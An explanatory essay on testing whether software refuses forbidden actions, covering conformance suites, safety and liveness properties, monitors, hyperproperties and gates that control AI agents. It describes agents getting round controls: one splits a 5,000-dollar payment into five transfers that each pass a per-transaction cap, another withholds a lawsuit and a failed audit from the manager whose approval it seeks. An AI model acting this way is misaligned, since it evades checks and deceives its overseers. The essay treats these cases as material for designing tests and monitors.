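# Testing whether software refuses what it should: conformance suites, invariants and third-party audits

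## What it means to test a refusal

Software that handles money, records or machinery usually works under rules about who may do what. A payments system should pay out only with approval, a hospital's record system should open a file only for staff entitled to read it, and an industrial controller should stop when an operator tells it to. A governance property is a rule about what a system may do, for whom and under what authority, and it must be possible for some behaviour to break it. A system follows such a rule by refusing, that is, by not carrying out requested actions that the rules forbid. Organisations support the claim that their software refuses correctly with test suites, mathematical proofs and reports by outside auditors. In a test, the simplest of these, someone asks the system to do something it should not do and checks the result.

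A test is a single run, but a requirement such as "the system never pays without approval" covers every possible run, including runs with payees, amounts and orders of events that nobody has thought of. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases from a "usually infinite execution domain". This matters less for an ordinary feature, since one printed invoice shows that the system can print an invoice. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* points out that preventing all unauthorised use is harder to demonstrate. It calls this "a negative kind of requirement", because anyone who wants to prove it must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

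### A payment gateway and three tests

Take a payment gateway, the program through which a company sends money to its suppliers. Staff can do four things in it. They can request a payment, naming a payee and an amount; approve a request; edit it; and release it, which is the step at which money leaves the account. The gateway should release a payment only if:

1. the requester's role allows that person to request payments;
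2. a different person has approved the payment;
3. the approval is less than 24 hours old at the moment of release;
4. the approval is for exactly this payee and this amount;
5. the day's total, with this payment included, stays within a limit, here 50,000 euros.

Checks of this sort now extend to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a reference model that the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published in July 2026. In that model, the system checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk thresholds before an action executes.

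The five conditions are the gateway's specification, the written statement of required behaviour that testers judge it against. The system under test is whatever copy and configuration of the gateway the testers run. The gate is the component inside it that decides whether a requested action goes ahead. (Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door; the gate corresponds to the guard.) A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and decisions in one run.

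Judging the trace then requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed result is right or wrong. It can be a listed answer, a formula or a second program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The three cases below use the simplest kind of oracle, an answer the tester wrote down beforehand. Rao is a payments clerk, Weiss is her supervisor, and the gateway has already released 20,000 euros on the day in question.

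| Case | Trace | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted control | 09:00 Rao requests 4,000 euros for Harbour Supplies; 10:00 Weiss approves; 15:00 Rao asks for release | The money leaves |
| Old approval | The same, except that Rao asks for release at 10:01 the next day | Refusal |
| Edit after approval | The same as the control, except that at 11:00 Rao edits the amount to 4,400 euros | Refusal |

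Each forbidden case differs from the control in only one respect. If the gateway pays in the control but refuses when only the approval's age has changed, that age is the likely reason for the refusal. The test oracle should check the bank balance as well as the gateway's message, because a gateway could display "refused" and still send the money.

A permitted control is a test case that the system should allow, paired with one that it should refuse. If a suite contains only forbidden requests, a gateway that refuses everything passes, and so does one that has lost its connection to the approvals database. Adding another thousand forbidden requests would not expose either fault, but a permitted control would, because the gateway would refuse a request it should allow.

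*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that review an agent's actions before they run. Each of its fifty scenarios put one operation, with a fixed amount and recipient, into two lawful and two forbidden contexts, so a reviewer that always approves or always blocks gets half of them wrong. One run with a small model compared a prompt asking for requirements, findings, evidence and a verdict with the same prompt plus a forced answer format. Neither version let through any of the 80 forbidden actions, so they look equally good on forbidden requests alone. Of the 80 lawful actions, the first version completed 10 and the second 71. The first had blocked only 22 of the forbidden actions because it judged them forbidden; it blocked the other 58 because its answer was unusable and the software stopped by default. These results come from one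 run of one model, but in repeated runs the same model still left about three quarters of the inputs without a usable decision. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) describes a similar result for systems of several agents, where one kind of review usually withheld the forbidden value but never delivered the permitted one beside it.

Wrongly accepted requests are harder to notice than wrongly refused ones. An unpaid supplier will call to complain, but a payment that the gateway should have stopped is unlikely to prompt a call. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this as a reason for denying by default. A mistake in a mechanism that lists what is permitted tends to cause a wrong refusal, which users find quickly. A mistake in one that lists what is excluded tends to let people in, and it may go unnoticed because normal use seldom includes improper requests. Months of trouble-free operation are therefore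 weak evidence that software refuses what it should, and testers need to make improper requests on purpose.

### Dijkstra's remark

Discussions of what tests can establish usually cite the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." He presented this as a corollary of an argument about a computer his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit accepts 2<sup>54</sup> pairs of numbers, about 18 quadrillion. A single multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample of the pairs, and may miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

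Dijkstra's remark means that when testers sample a mechanism from outside, one wrong result proves that it isn't always right, but no number of right results shows what it does with the inputs nobody tried. He did not claim that passed tests are worthless as evidence, and he objected to trying every input because of the time it would take. When there are few enough inputs to try them all, doing so does show that none of them goes wrong, as long as the mechanism gives the same answer each time.

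The gateway has parts of both sorts. If the gate receives five yes-or-no answers, one for each condition, there are 32 possible combinations, and a tester can run them all in a second. Exactly one should lead to a release. The part that works out those answers from real payments has too many possible inputs to test them all. Amounts up to 50,000 euros, counted in cents, combined with approval ages up to 24 hours, counted in seconds, make about 432 billion pairs. Testing them at a thousand a second would take nearly fourteen years, without varying the payee or the order of events.

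Dijkstra concluded that one must look inside the mechanism and use its structure. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, replied with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. They added that its practical use depends on being able to show that a given test is reliable. The theorem is compatible with Dijkstra's conclusion. A tester who knows that the gate makes a single comparison, of the approval's age with 24 hours, can learn a great deal from one case on each side of that limit, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the two results.

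### Routes around the gate

So far, we have considered only requests that reach the access check. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and advised designers to be suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

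The gateway could break the principle in each of these places. After a crash, a recovery job might resend every payment marked "pending" without consulting the gate. A database administrator doing maintenance might be able to write "released" into the payments table by hand. The gate itself might store the answer "approved" at 10:00 and reuse it at 15:00, after Rao's edit. The third test case would catch this last fault, which lies inside the gate. No test of the gate can catch the other two, because they bypass it. Even if the gate answered ten thousand test requests correctly, a recovery job could still resend payments without consulting it.

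Recent designs for controlling AI agents separate the decision to refuse an action from the enforcement of that decision. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines the gate as a function that takes the proposed action, the agent's credentials and the policy, and returns a log entry and a decision to allow, deny or escalate. Some of the requirements concern only the function, so a tester can check them by calling it. The same inputs must give the same decision, every valid input must get a decision, and expired credentials or a missing policy must lead to denial. The platform around the function has to enforce a separate requirement that no action can execute unless the decision was "allow".

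To test for paths around a check, somebody first has to list the paths. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a preprint on an operating system for AI agents, claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through a check. A rebuilt test program then listed the paths that an agent could actually reach and found 59, of which 43 passed through a check. The author withdrew the claim and disclosed six unchecked paths among the low-level system calls. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) allows a claim of no bypass only if every reachable path with the same effect is on the list and passes through the check. Its stress tests found 11 bypasses, and its claim excludes the paths where they occurred, because a detected bypass disqualifies its path. The rule is a good one, but it depends on a complete list, since the tests cover only listed paths.

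### From "all tests passed" to "the system refuses what it should"

Suppose the gateway passes its whole suite. What else has to be true before its owners can say that it refuses what it should? Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, put part of the answer in exact form. He argued that nobody can evaluate a set of tests T on its own. It needs an oracle O and a set of hypotheses H about the program, and the three should fit together so that

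H + success of T via O ⟺ correctness.

Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. A tester who assumes the program is correct needs no tests, while one who runs every possible case needs to assume very little. Practical suites lie between these extremes, and Bernot complained that people usually leave their hypotheses unstated.

"Correctness" in his formula means that one program agrees with one written specification. An owner wants to know about the rule the specification was meant to capture and about the program that is moving the money today. The argument therefore needs five premises. The first links the rule to the specification, the last links the program that was checked to the one now running, and the other three connect the specification to the checked program.

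1. The property is testable. Some finite trace must exist that would show the rule broken. A release on a 25-hour-old approval is such a trace. No trace of the gateway could show that Weiss approved without thinking, and kinds of rule differ a good deal in this respect.

2. The specification says what its owners meant. "A different person has approved it" easily turns into "a different user account has approved it". If Rao has two accounts, the gateway can then pass every test derived from the specification while she approves her own payments. Tests take the specification as given, so more of them will not help. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, are careful on this point: their control system for financial agents matched the reference answer in all 616 cases of a catalogue written for the purpose, and they call the result conformance, "not independent safety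 accuracy".

3. The oracle is right. It can err by accepting wrong behaviour or by rejecting right behaviour. If the oracle is a second program that borrows the gateway's own routine for computing the age of an approval, the two will agree on every approval whose age the routine gets wrong. Human judges err too. When three people with security experience independently labelled the 200 contexts in the study by Jing and colleagues, they were unanimous on 186, and later discussion overturned three of the majority labels.

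4. The untested cases behave like the tested ones. Having seen a refusal at 24 hours and one minute, the tester infers refusals at 30 hours and at 300. That is sound if one comparison handles them all, and unsound if a separate piece of code deals with approvals older than a week. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, observe that every testing method assumes something about the system, since an erratic or "diabolic" one may pass a set of tests and fail later. In their own setting they assume that results do not depend on hidden internal state. The gateway's daily total is exactly such state unless the test case fixes it: the same release can be right at 11:00 and forbidden at 16:00. The recovery job that skips the gate breaks this premise too, being an untested case that behaves quite unlike the tested ones.

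5. The tested system is the one in use. The testers may have run a copy with the limit set to 50,000 euros while the live configuration file has 500,000, or a programmer may have changed the edit function a week after the tests. The recovery job may exist only on the live machine. In each case the test report can be accurate in every line and still describe a different system from the one that pays the suppliers.

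## Which governance rules a test can check

The first of the five premises was that the property is testable, meaning that some finite trace would show the rule broken. Some governance rules, as usually written, are not testable in this sense, and others need evidence that no single trace contains. Here are five ordinary rules, with the least evidence that would show each one broken.

| Rule | Least evidence that would refute it |
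|---|---|
| No payment leaves without approval | One run in which an unapproved payment leaves |
| Every appeal receives an answer | None, until the rule names a deadline |
| A reply must not reveal whether a file exists | Two runs, one with the file and one without |
| The company contacts a customer at most once a day | One day's messages from all its agents together |
| The approver must be properly informed | A person's judgement of what the approver needed to know |

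### Rules that forbid something

"No payment leaves without approval" is a safety property, in a technical sense unrelated to accidents. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a definition that later work follows. A safety property rules out some "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point in a run and that nothing afterwards can remedy. In symbols, let σ be a run and σ<sub>i</sub> its first i steps. A rule P is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks P, there is some i such that every continuation of σ<sub>i</sub> breaks P.

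Suppose money leaves an account at step 7 and nobody approved the payment in steps 1 to 6. A refund at step 8 would limit the loss, and a late approval would complete the record, but the money would still have left without approval. A tester therefore only has to request an unapproved payment and check whether money leaves the account.

Checking a finished trace against such a rule is mechanical. On a finite trace, a safety property expands into a formula about the recorded steps, and a standard solver can decide whether the formula holds. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that relies on this method.

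### Rules that require something

Suppose a tester files an appeal and gets no answer for thirty days. The system still hasn't broken the rule that every appeal receives an answer, because an answer could arrive on day 31. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of rule a liveness property. It requires something good to happen eventually, and every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite trace can refute it by itself. A tester who can also read the program may be able to refute it, for instance by finding that the program deletes appeals after a week and has no way to restore them.

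The usual remedy is a deadline. "Every appeal receives an answer within 30 days" is a safety property, since a run that passes day 30 without an answer violates it, and no later answer can undo the violation. The tester can file an appeal and wait, or run a copy of the system with its clock set forward. However, somebody has to choose the number of days, and an answer on day 31, which the old rule allowed, becomes a violation. The new rule also doesn't require an answer once the deadline has passed, so the owners may want to keep the open-ended duty as well, even though no test can show that it has been violated.

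Many rules combine a prohibition with a duty. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property (something must never happen) and a liveness property (something must eventually happen). The rule "Approved payments leave, and no others do" prohibits sending unapproved payments and requires sending approved ones. A payment gateway that refuses everything satisfies the prohibition but fails the duty. A tester can check the duty by submitting an approved payment as a control, and sets the deadline by deciding how long to wait for the money.

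Some languages for writing AI agents' rules cannot express a duty. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that a policy without temporal operators (terms such as "eventually" or "until") can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. Such a policy could require consent before an agent deletes a record, but not that the agent notify the owner afterwards.

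### What a monitor can enforce

A tester looks for violations, while a monitor is meant to prevent them as the system runs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Firewalls and operating system access checks are monitors of this kind.

His argument has three steps. The monitor has only the current run to go on, so the rule must judge each run by itself. It has no information about the future, and the program might halt at any moment, so it can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it. And it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this sort can't enforce anything else. (A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some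 rules that aren't safety properties.)

In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service. But it can't make the program deliver, so a program that takes the money and then halts breaks no rule the monitor can enforce.

Such a monitor can't even enforce all safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. Schneider notes that counting program steps instead of seconds makes the limit enforceable, since the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. But this defeats most of the rule's purpose, because halting the program doesn't help the person waiting. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such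 as the passing of time. A tester only needs to observe, so the 30-day limit on appeals is testable even though a monitor can't enforce it.

Schneider also warned that a formal rule may not mean the same as the informal rule it is based on. His example was the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The formal version matches the informal one only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program could send a message, and some of those may lie deep in the system. Rules about "payment" and "approval" depend on their definitions in the same way. A test can detect a violation only if the definitions include the events involved.

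### Rules that need two runs

Suppose someone without permission asks for a file, and the system replies "access denied" if the file exists and "not found" if it doesn't. Because the replies differ, that person can learn whether the file exists, even though neither reply discloses anything from it. A reader who sees only one of the replies has no reason to object.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such rules. An ordinary property permits or forbids single runs, while a hyperproperty permits or forbids whole systems, treating each system as the set of all the runs it can produce. The standard example is noninterference, defined by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982, which requires that the actions of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. In its simplest two-run form, any two runs with the same public inputs must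 have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if any violation can be proved with at most k finite traces. The two-run form of the file rule is 2-safety.

To test this rule, a tester prepares two copies of the system that differ only in whether the file exists, sends both the same request and compares everything the outsider can observe, including how long each reply takes. Treating the two copies as one larger system also turns the rule into a safety property, where the bad event is any moment at which their public outputs differ. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same construction works for every k-safety rule, with k copies. The reduction is exact, but the tester must be able to change the secret while holding everything else fixed, and logs from the live system seldom contain two runs that differ only in the secret.

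Random behaviour makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives the example of a journal editor with two recommendations on an article. If the editor follows a different one in each of two runs, that alone breaks noninterference, even if the editor consulted nothing secret. Generalised noninterference allows such free choices. It requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. But a tester who hasn't seen the third run can't conclude that the system can't produce it, and Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of runs refutes a rule of this type. Rules about which outputs are possible can also be too lenient. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs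 don't depend on the secret, so it satisfies a rule requiring this, although it sometimes prints the secret.

Strict noninterference also forbids generally accepted behavior. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) notes that even a password checker violates it, because each reply reveals whether a guess was right. The paper favors limiting how much information leaks, which requires somebody to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

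A version of the file rule that is easier to test is "every refused request gets the reply 'not available'", which a single run can refute. This version doesn't cover how long the reply takes, so timing may still leak the information. It also forbids a more helpful message even where that message would reveal nothing. Schneider makes the general point that a stricter rule can replace one that a monitor can't enforce, but may forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs satisfies every prohibition.

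*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. In its main example, a scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free, but the reasons the user is busy, such as a confidential job interview, must not influence which slots it offers. Any single offer of a free slot looks proper, so a test has to compare two runs with the same free slots but different reasons. If the assistant offers different slots in the two runs, that is evidence of a violation.

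They prove that a monitor which looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violations of this rule. Any offer that a leaking assistant makes could also have come from an assistant that ignores the reasons, so flagging it would be a false alarm. The monitor could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons, but it would then block proper offers too. When Pandey and colleagues showed nine language models the individual actions from a violating pair, the models approved almost all of them, but they flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. A solver constructed the pair, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often agents leak this way.

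A tester is better placed than such a monitor because the tester can prepare the two calendars. If a language model varies its answers, one differing pair may still be due to chance, so the tester has to repeat both set-ups and compare how often each offer appears. The comparison gives statistical evidence rather than an outright refutation.

### Single steps, whole paths and several agents

A check that looks at one action at a time can also fail to enforce a rule about a sequence of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes rules that can use four inputs: which agent is acting, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that develops checks of this kind. Ordinary access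 control typically uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can allow an agent to read a database of confidential deals and to send email, but it can't forbid an email to an outsider on the ground that the agent has just read the database.

Most rules on paths are still safety properties, so one run can refute them. Pandey and colleagues divide an agent's authorisation into five concerns, and only one, the purpose rule in the calendar example, requires comparing runs. For the others, a test case must be a sequence of actions, and the oracle must check the history as well as the last step.

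*Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article by the market research firm Forrester, describes an agent that is asked to pay 5,000 dollars under a cap of 1,000 dollars per transaction. The agent makes five transfers of 1,000 dollars, and each passes the check. A test would catch this if it requested 5,000 dollars and added up what left the account, but not if it only tried single payments. Forrester reports that one remedy is to allow only one payment per invoice. That rule is easy to test, but it also blocks honest instalments, and a supplier can get around it by sending five invoices.

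Small differences in wording matter more when a rule refers to earlier events. One of the sample rules from Kaptein and colleagues blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if no human approval appears earlier in its path. Read literally, this rule would let a single approval at the start unlock every later external action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states a tighter rule, which requires approval for the same object before an irreversible action on it. A test in which a person approves one action and the agent then attempts another would distinguish the two rules.

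Pandey and colleagues also ran a live agent that could break a consent rule through a series of permitted steps, and it did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while a guard that considered the steps in combination eliminated the failures. In a separate offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of failure they tried. That result is encouraging about the model but doesn't show whether a guard works, because a guard can stop a violation only if the agent attempts one.

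In Forrester's version of the contact limit, five agents each manage a product line and each keep to one message per customer per day, so the customer receives five messages. The violation appears in the combined log at the second message but not in any single agent's trace, so the company's rule is a safety property of the whole group. To test it, the tester gives two agents a reason to write to the same customer on the same day and counts the messages that arrive.

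To obey the rule, the agents need a shared counter that each one checks and updates before it sends. If two agents read the counter at the same moment, both may see zero and send, so the test should include simultaneous requests. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Kyvvu's product, whose shared record takes time to update and may miss violations when many agents run at once. The company could instead give each agent its own weekday for sending. Testers could then check each agent separately, and the separate rules would together guarantee the company's limit. However, an agent with urgent news on another day would have to wait.

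Researchers disagree about how far current tools cover such cases. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, write that enforcement is still limited to single agents. That seems too sweeping, since *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) had already presented a system whose decisions can depend on events in other agents. There is less disagreement about long tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that runtime monitors provide guarantees for only one step or a short stretch ahead. Lotfi and colleagues also observe that most benchmarks for agents contain no concrete policy. Without one, a tester can measure whether the agent finished its task but has no rule to check its behavior against.

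### Rules that need human judgement

Forrester also describes an agent that must ask a procurement manager to approve a supplier. The agent reports that its preferred supplier has the lowest unit cost, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company. It leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit, and the manager approves. The trace shows that the right person approved the right supplier at the right time, so every mechanical check passes.

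The trace may well contain all the evidence, including which facts the agent found and which it passed along. But the test lacks an oracle to determine whether an omission mattered. A reviewer would surely object to leaving out a lawsuit, but probably not to leaving out a supplier's postcode, and no general formula separates the two.

The company could rewrite the rule as a checklist, so that no approval counts unless the screen showed price, delivery time, lawsuits and recent audits. A single run in which an approval counts without one of these items would show that the software breaks the rule. But the checklist misses any important fact that nobody thought to list, and a manager may overlook the two items that matter in a list of forty. Kaptein and colleagues similarly note that human approval can become a rubber stamp when a reviewer has too much material and too little time. Testers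 could also plant known defects in prepared cases and count how many the managers catch. This measures whether the managers were well enough informed to notice those defects, though managers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual.

Some rules take less judgement to check than they first appear to. In another of Forrester's examples, a user asks for the cheapest compliant hosting provider, and the agent recommends one that costs 40 per cent more, because it is faster to set up. A tester with a list of compliant providers and their prices can show that the recommendation is wrong, even though it sounds reasonable.

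Conversely, a rule that looks mechanical may depend on its writer's judgements. Pandey and colleagues say that specifying what an agent's purpose allows it to disclose can take substantial human judgement, and that a mistake there changes which disclosures count as violations. The 30-day rule on appeals also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer.

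## Conformance suites and what agreement with a specification shows

One tester can keep all five of the payment gateway's rules in mind. Specifications that several companies implement are much longer, and buyers want the same tests run on every product. A conformance suite is a fixed set of tests, derived from a specification, that testers can run on any implementation of it. Much of the vocabulary comes from telecommunications, where equipment from different makers has to work together.

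### From requirement to verdict

The author of a suite first splits the specification into numbered requirements, each narrow enough that one observable behaviour would break it. For each requirement the author then writes a test purpose, which names the situation the tester must bring about and the behaviour to look for. The exact steps come last, because they differ between products while the purpose stays the same. Three of the gateway's rules might give these entries:

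| Requirement | Test purpose | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| G-3: the approval is less than 24 hours old at release | Ask for release of a payment that meets every other condition, with an approval 24 hours and one minute old | Refusal |
| G-4: the approval is for exactly this payee and amount | Change the amount after approval, leave everything else alone, and ask for release | Refusal |
| G-5: the day's total stays within 50,000 euros | With 48,000 euros already released, ask for release of an approved payment of 2,001 euros | Refusal |

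Each entry needs a control case that the software should permit. For G-5, this is a payment of 2,000 euros, which brings the total to exactly 50,000.

A test run ends in one of three verdicts. "Pass" means that the tester reached the situation named in the purpose and saw the right behaviour, "fail" means that the system did something the specification forbids, and "inconclusive" means that the run never reached the situation. Suppose that in the G-3 test Weiss's session expires before the gateway records her approval. When Rao asks for release the next day, the gateway correctly refuses, but only because there is no approval at all, so the run doesn't test how the gateway handles old approvals. A tester with only two verdicts would probably write "pass", since no money left the account, and would be making the same mistake as passing the gateway that had lost its approvals database.

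Few products implement a whole specification, so suites usually come with profiles or levels. A profile lists the requirements that apply to one kind of product, such as a gateway without an editing function. Levels are cumulative, so a product at the second level must also meet every requirement of the first. A claim of conformance has to name the profile or level and the version of the specification so that readers can tell which tests it refers to.

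### Tretmans's relation

Before anyone can ask how well a suite tests conformance, somebody has to define it. Tretmans, in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence* (1996), studied the problem for systems that take inputs and produce outputs. The relation that came out of his work goes by the name ioco, short for input-output conformance. A system i conforms to a specification s under this condition:

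i ioco s ⟺ for every trace σ that s describes, out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

Here out(i after σ) is the set of outputs the system could produce next, once σ has happened, and out(s after σ) is the set the specification allows next. So in every situation the specification describes, the system may produce only outputs the specification allows. Silence, which Tretmans calls quiescence, counts as an output, so a system that hangs when the specification requires an answer doesn't conform.

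In one trace, Rao requests 4,000 euros, Weiss approves, the tester moves the clock forward 25 hours and Rao asks for release. The specification allows only one output, a refusal.

| Gateway | Possible outputs after the trace | Conforms here? |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses at this point | refuse | Yes |
| Ignores the age of approvals | pay | No |
| Checks the age, except when busy | refuse, pay | No |
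| Crashes on old approvals | silence | No |

The third gateway is hard to test because the relation compares whole sets of possible outputs, but one run shows only one. When traffic is light, that output will be a refusal.

The condition is also one-sided, in that a system may do less than the specification allows. Suppose the specification allows both "pay" and "refuse" as answers to a proper request, to cover days when the bank's connection is down. A gateway that refuses every request then conforms. A permitted control catches this gateway only if the specification requires payment for the request being tested.

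A gap in the specification has a similar effect, because the condition covers only traces that the specification describes. If the specification doesn't mention restarting after a crash, a gateway conforms no matter what it does after restarting, even if it sends every pending payment again. This can be convenient because it lets engineers test against an unfinished specification, but it is a poor default for a rule about what a system must never do. The author has to describe the restart in the specification to constrain what the gateway does afterward.

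With conformance defined, two qualities of a test suite T become exact:

- T is sound if i ioco s ⟹ i passes T. It never fails a correct system.
- T is exhaustive if i passes T ⟹ i ioco s. It fails every incorrect system.

Soundness and exhaustiveness are each easy to achieve alone. An empty suite is sound, and a suite that fails every product is exhaustive. Tretmans gave an algorithm that generates tests from a specification and proved that the resulting suite has both properties, but the suite may contain infinitely many tests. A finite part of it is still sound but generally not exhaustive, although *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) shows that a finite suite can be both under certain assumptions about the specification and the implementation. In ordinary practice, therefore, Dijkstra's remark still applies, and only a failed test is conclusive.

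A conformance suite can also be unsound, meaning that it fails correct software. If the specification doesn't fix the wording of refusals, for example, a test that expects "approval expired" will fail a correct gateway that answers "approval no longer valid". After a few such failures, developers learn to distrust the suite, or they change correct software to satisfy it.

### When the same people write the rules and the answers

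Tretmans's definitions assume that the specification is correct. The catalogue of 616 cases by Tang and colleagues shows how much depends on this assumption. Their control system, SAGE-Fin, sits between a financial agent and the channels through which it replies to customers, places trading orders and changes risk policy. To use a channel, the agent needs a receipt from a trusted component for that exact reply, order or policy. SAGE-Fin checks the circumstances again when the agent uses the receipt, because prices, account details or policies may have changed.

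Tang and colleagues wrote 28 of the cases individually, including eight in which a receipt is valid when issued but something later changes for the worse. Another 12 cases each pair a type of receipt with a channel, correctly in two cases and wrongly in ten. A program generated the remaining 576 by combining six factors, including data freshness, market state, position size and wording. The full policy requires refusal in 587 cases and approval in 29.

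Tang and colleagues ran these 616 cases through a prototype of the gate and a reference evaluator, which applies the written rules to structured descriptions of each case. The two programs reached the same decision in every case. Neither could read the expected answers, so copying doesn't explain the agreement. This is evidence that the prototype implements the rules as the reference does, at least for yes-or-no decisions on these inputs. The comparison could have exposed a mistake such as typing "more than" for "at least" at a limit that the cases touch. But Tang and colleagues developed the connection between catalogue and prototype against the same cases, so they had the chance to fix mismatches before the final count.

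The paper also reports that the full system wrongly approved 0 of the 587 cases, and describes this zero as true "by construction". The 587 cases are defined as those that the full policy refuses, so the number it approves must be zero, whatever the policy is. A reckless policy that refused only three cases would score 0 out of 3.

The comparison with a weaker version is more informative. This version checks a receipt when it is issued but not when the agent uses it. It refused 526 of the 616 cases and approved 90. The full system, which also checks at use, approved 29 of those 90 and refused the other 61, so the second check is not redundant. In all eight of the hand-written cases with a late change, it turned an approval into a refusal.

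The rate of 61 in 587, or 10.4 per cent, doesn't estimate how often a system without the second check would go wrong in use, because the authors chose the mix of cases. If they had generated another 576 cases with data already stale when the agent applied for a receipt, both versions would have refused them all, and the rate would have fallen to 61 in 1,163, about 5 per cent, with no change to either program. The same caution applies to the results for three cruder sets of rules, such as a fixed checklist, which each approved about half of the 587 cases (between 294 and 296).

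None of these figures could reveal a wrong rule. Suppose the company's written policy says that an approval lapses at the end of the working day, and the person who writes the gateway's specification takes this to mean 24 hours. The same person writes the test cases. One case has an approval at 17:00 on Monday, a request for release at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the expected answer "pay". The reference program and the prototype both pay, which matches the expected answer. The company's policy forbids the payment, but the test doesn't detect the error because the author's misunderstanding is in both the rule and the expected answer.

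Tang and colleagues disclose that the SAGE-Fin prototype doesn't stop an agent from using the same receipt twice for the same order. The prototype still matched the listed answers for all 616 cases in the catalogue, so none of those cases can call for refusal on that ground alone. Tang and colleagues found the gap by thinking about their design.

People can find a wrong rule by working out the right answers from a source other than the specification. People who know the company's policy but haven't seen the specification could label the cases. Each disagreement with the program would be worth investigating, though some would turn out to be the labellers' mistakes. Tang and colleagues plan a test like this, with independent labels on production records, but have no results yet. They do have some evidence from use, because the part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers has run on a digital-asset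 platform. A separate operational team reviewed it favourably there, but the company did not allow Tang and colleagues to publish any figures. Only three of the 616 cases go through the prototype's check on replies. The catalogue covers the checks on trades and policies far more heavily, but those checks remain prototypes.

### Levels and self-run tests

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) is open-source software that checks an agent's actions against a policy. Other organisations can run its conformance suite themselves. *AGT Conformance* sets out 17 numbered requirements at three cumulative levels. Baseline has six, Standard adds six on identity and communication between agents, and Advanced adds five, including isolated execution and signing keys that never leave protected hardware. The suite has nine test files, one for each underlying specification, and each test's name includes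 the section it covers, so developers can trace a failure directly to the requirement.

Tests can establish more about some requirements than others. B-5 says that an error during policy evaluation must lead to denial. A tester can cause such an error and check whether the software denies the request. There are many possible errors, but each test exercises the rule. B-1 says that the software must intercept every tool call (an agent's request to run a program or use a service) before the call runs, and forbids paths around the check. A test can confirm that the software intercepted the calls the tester made, but not that it would intercept calls that take a route nobody listed, which is the difficulty the recovery job posed for the gateway.

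It also matters whose software the tests exercise. An organisation that follows Microsoft's instructions installs the toolkit's own packages and runs the test files that come with them, so it learns only that its copy of the toolkit passes. Its customers would want to know whether its own application sends every tool call through the toolkit, and somebody has to write further tests around the application to find that out.

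To claim Baseline or Standard conformance, an organisation must run the suite, link to the results, name a contact and report at least one deployment, though an evaluation counts. Advanced claims also need hardware measurements and a sample of the audit log. The listed conditions don't require anyone else to rerun the suite.

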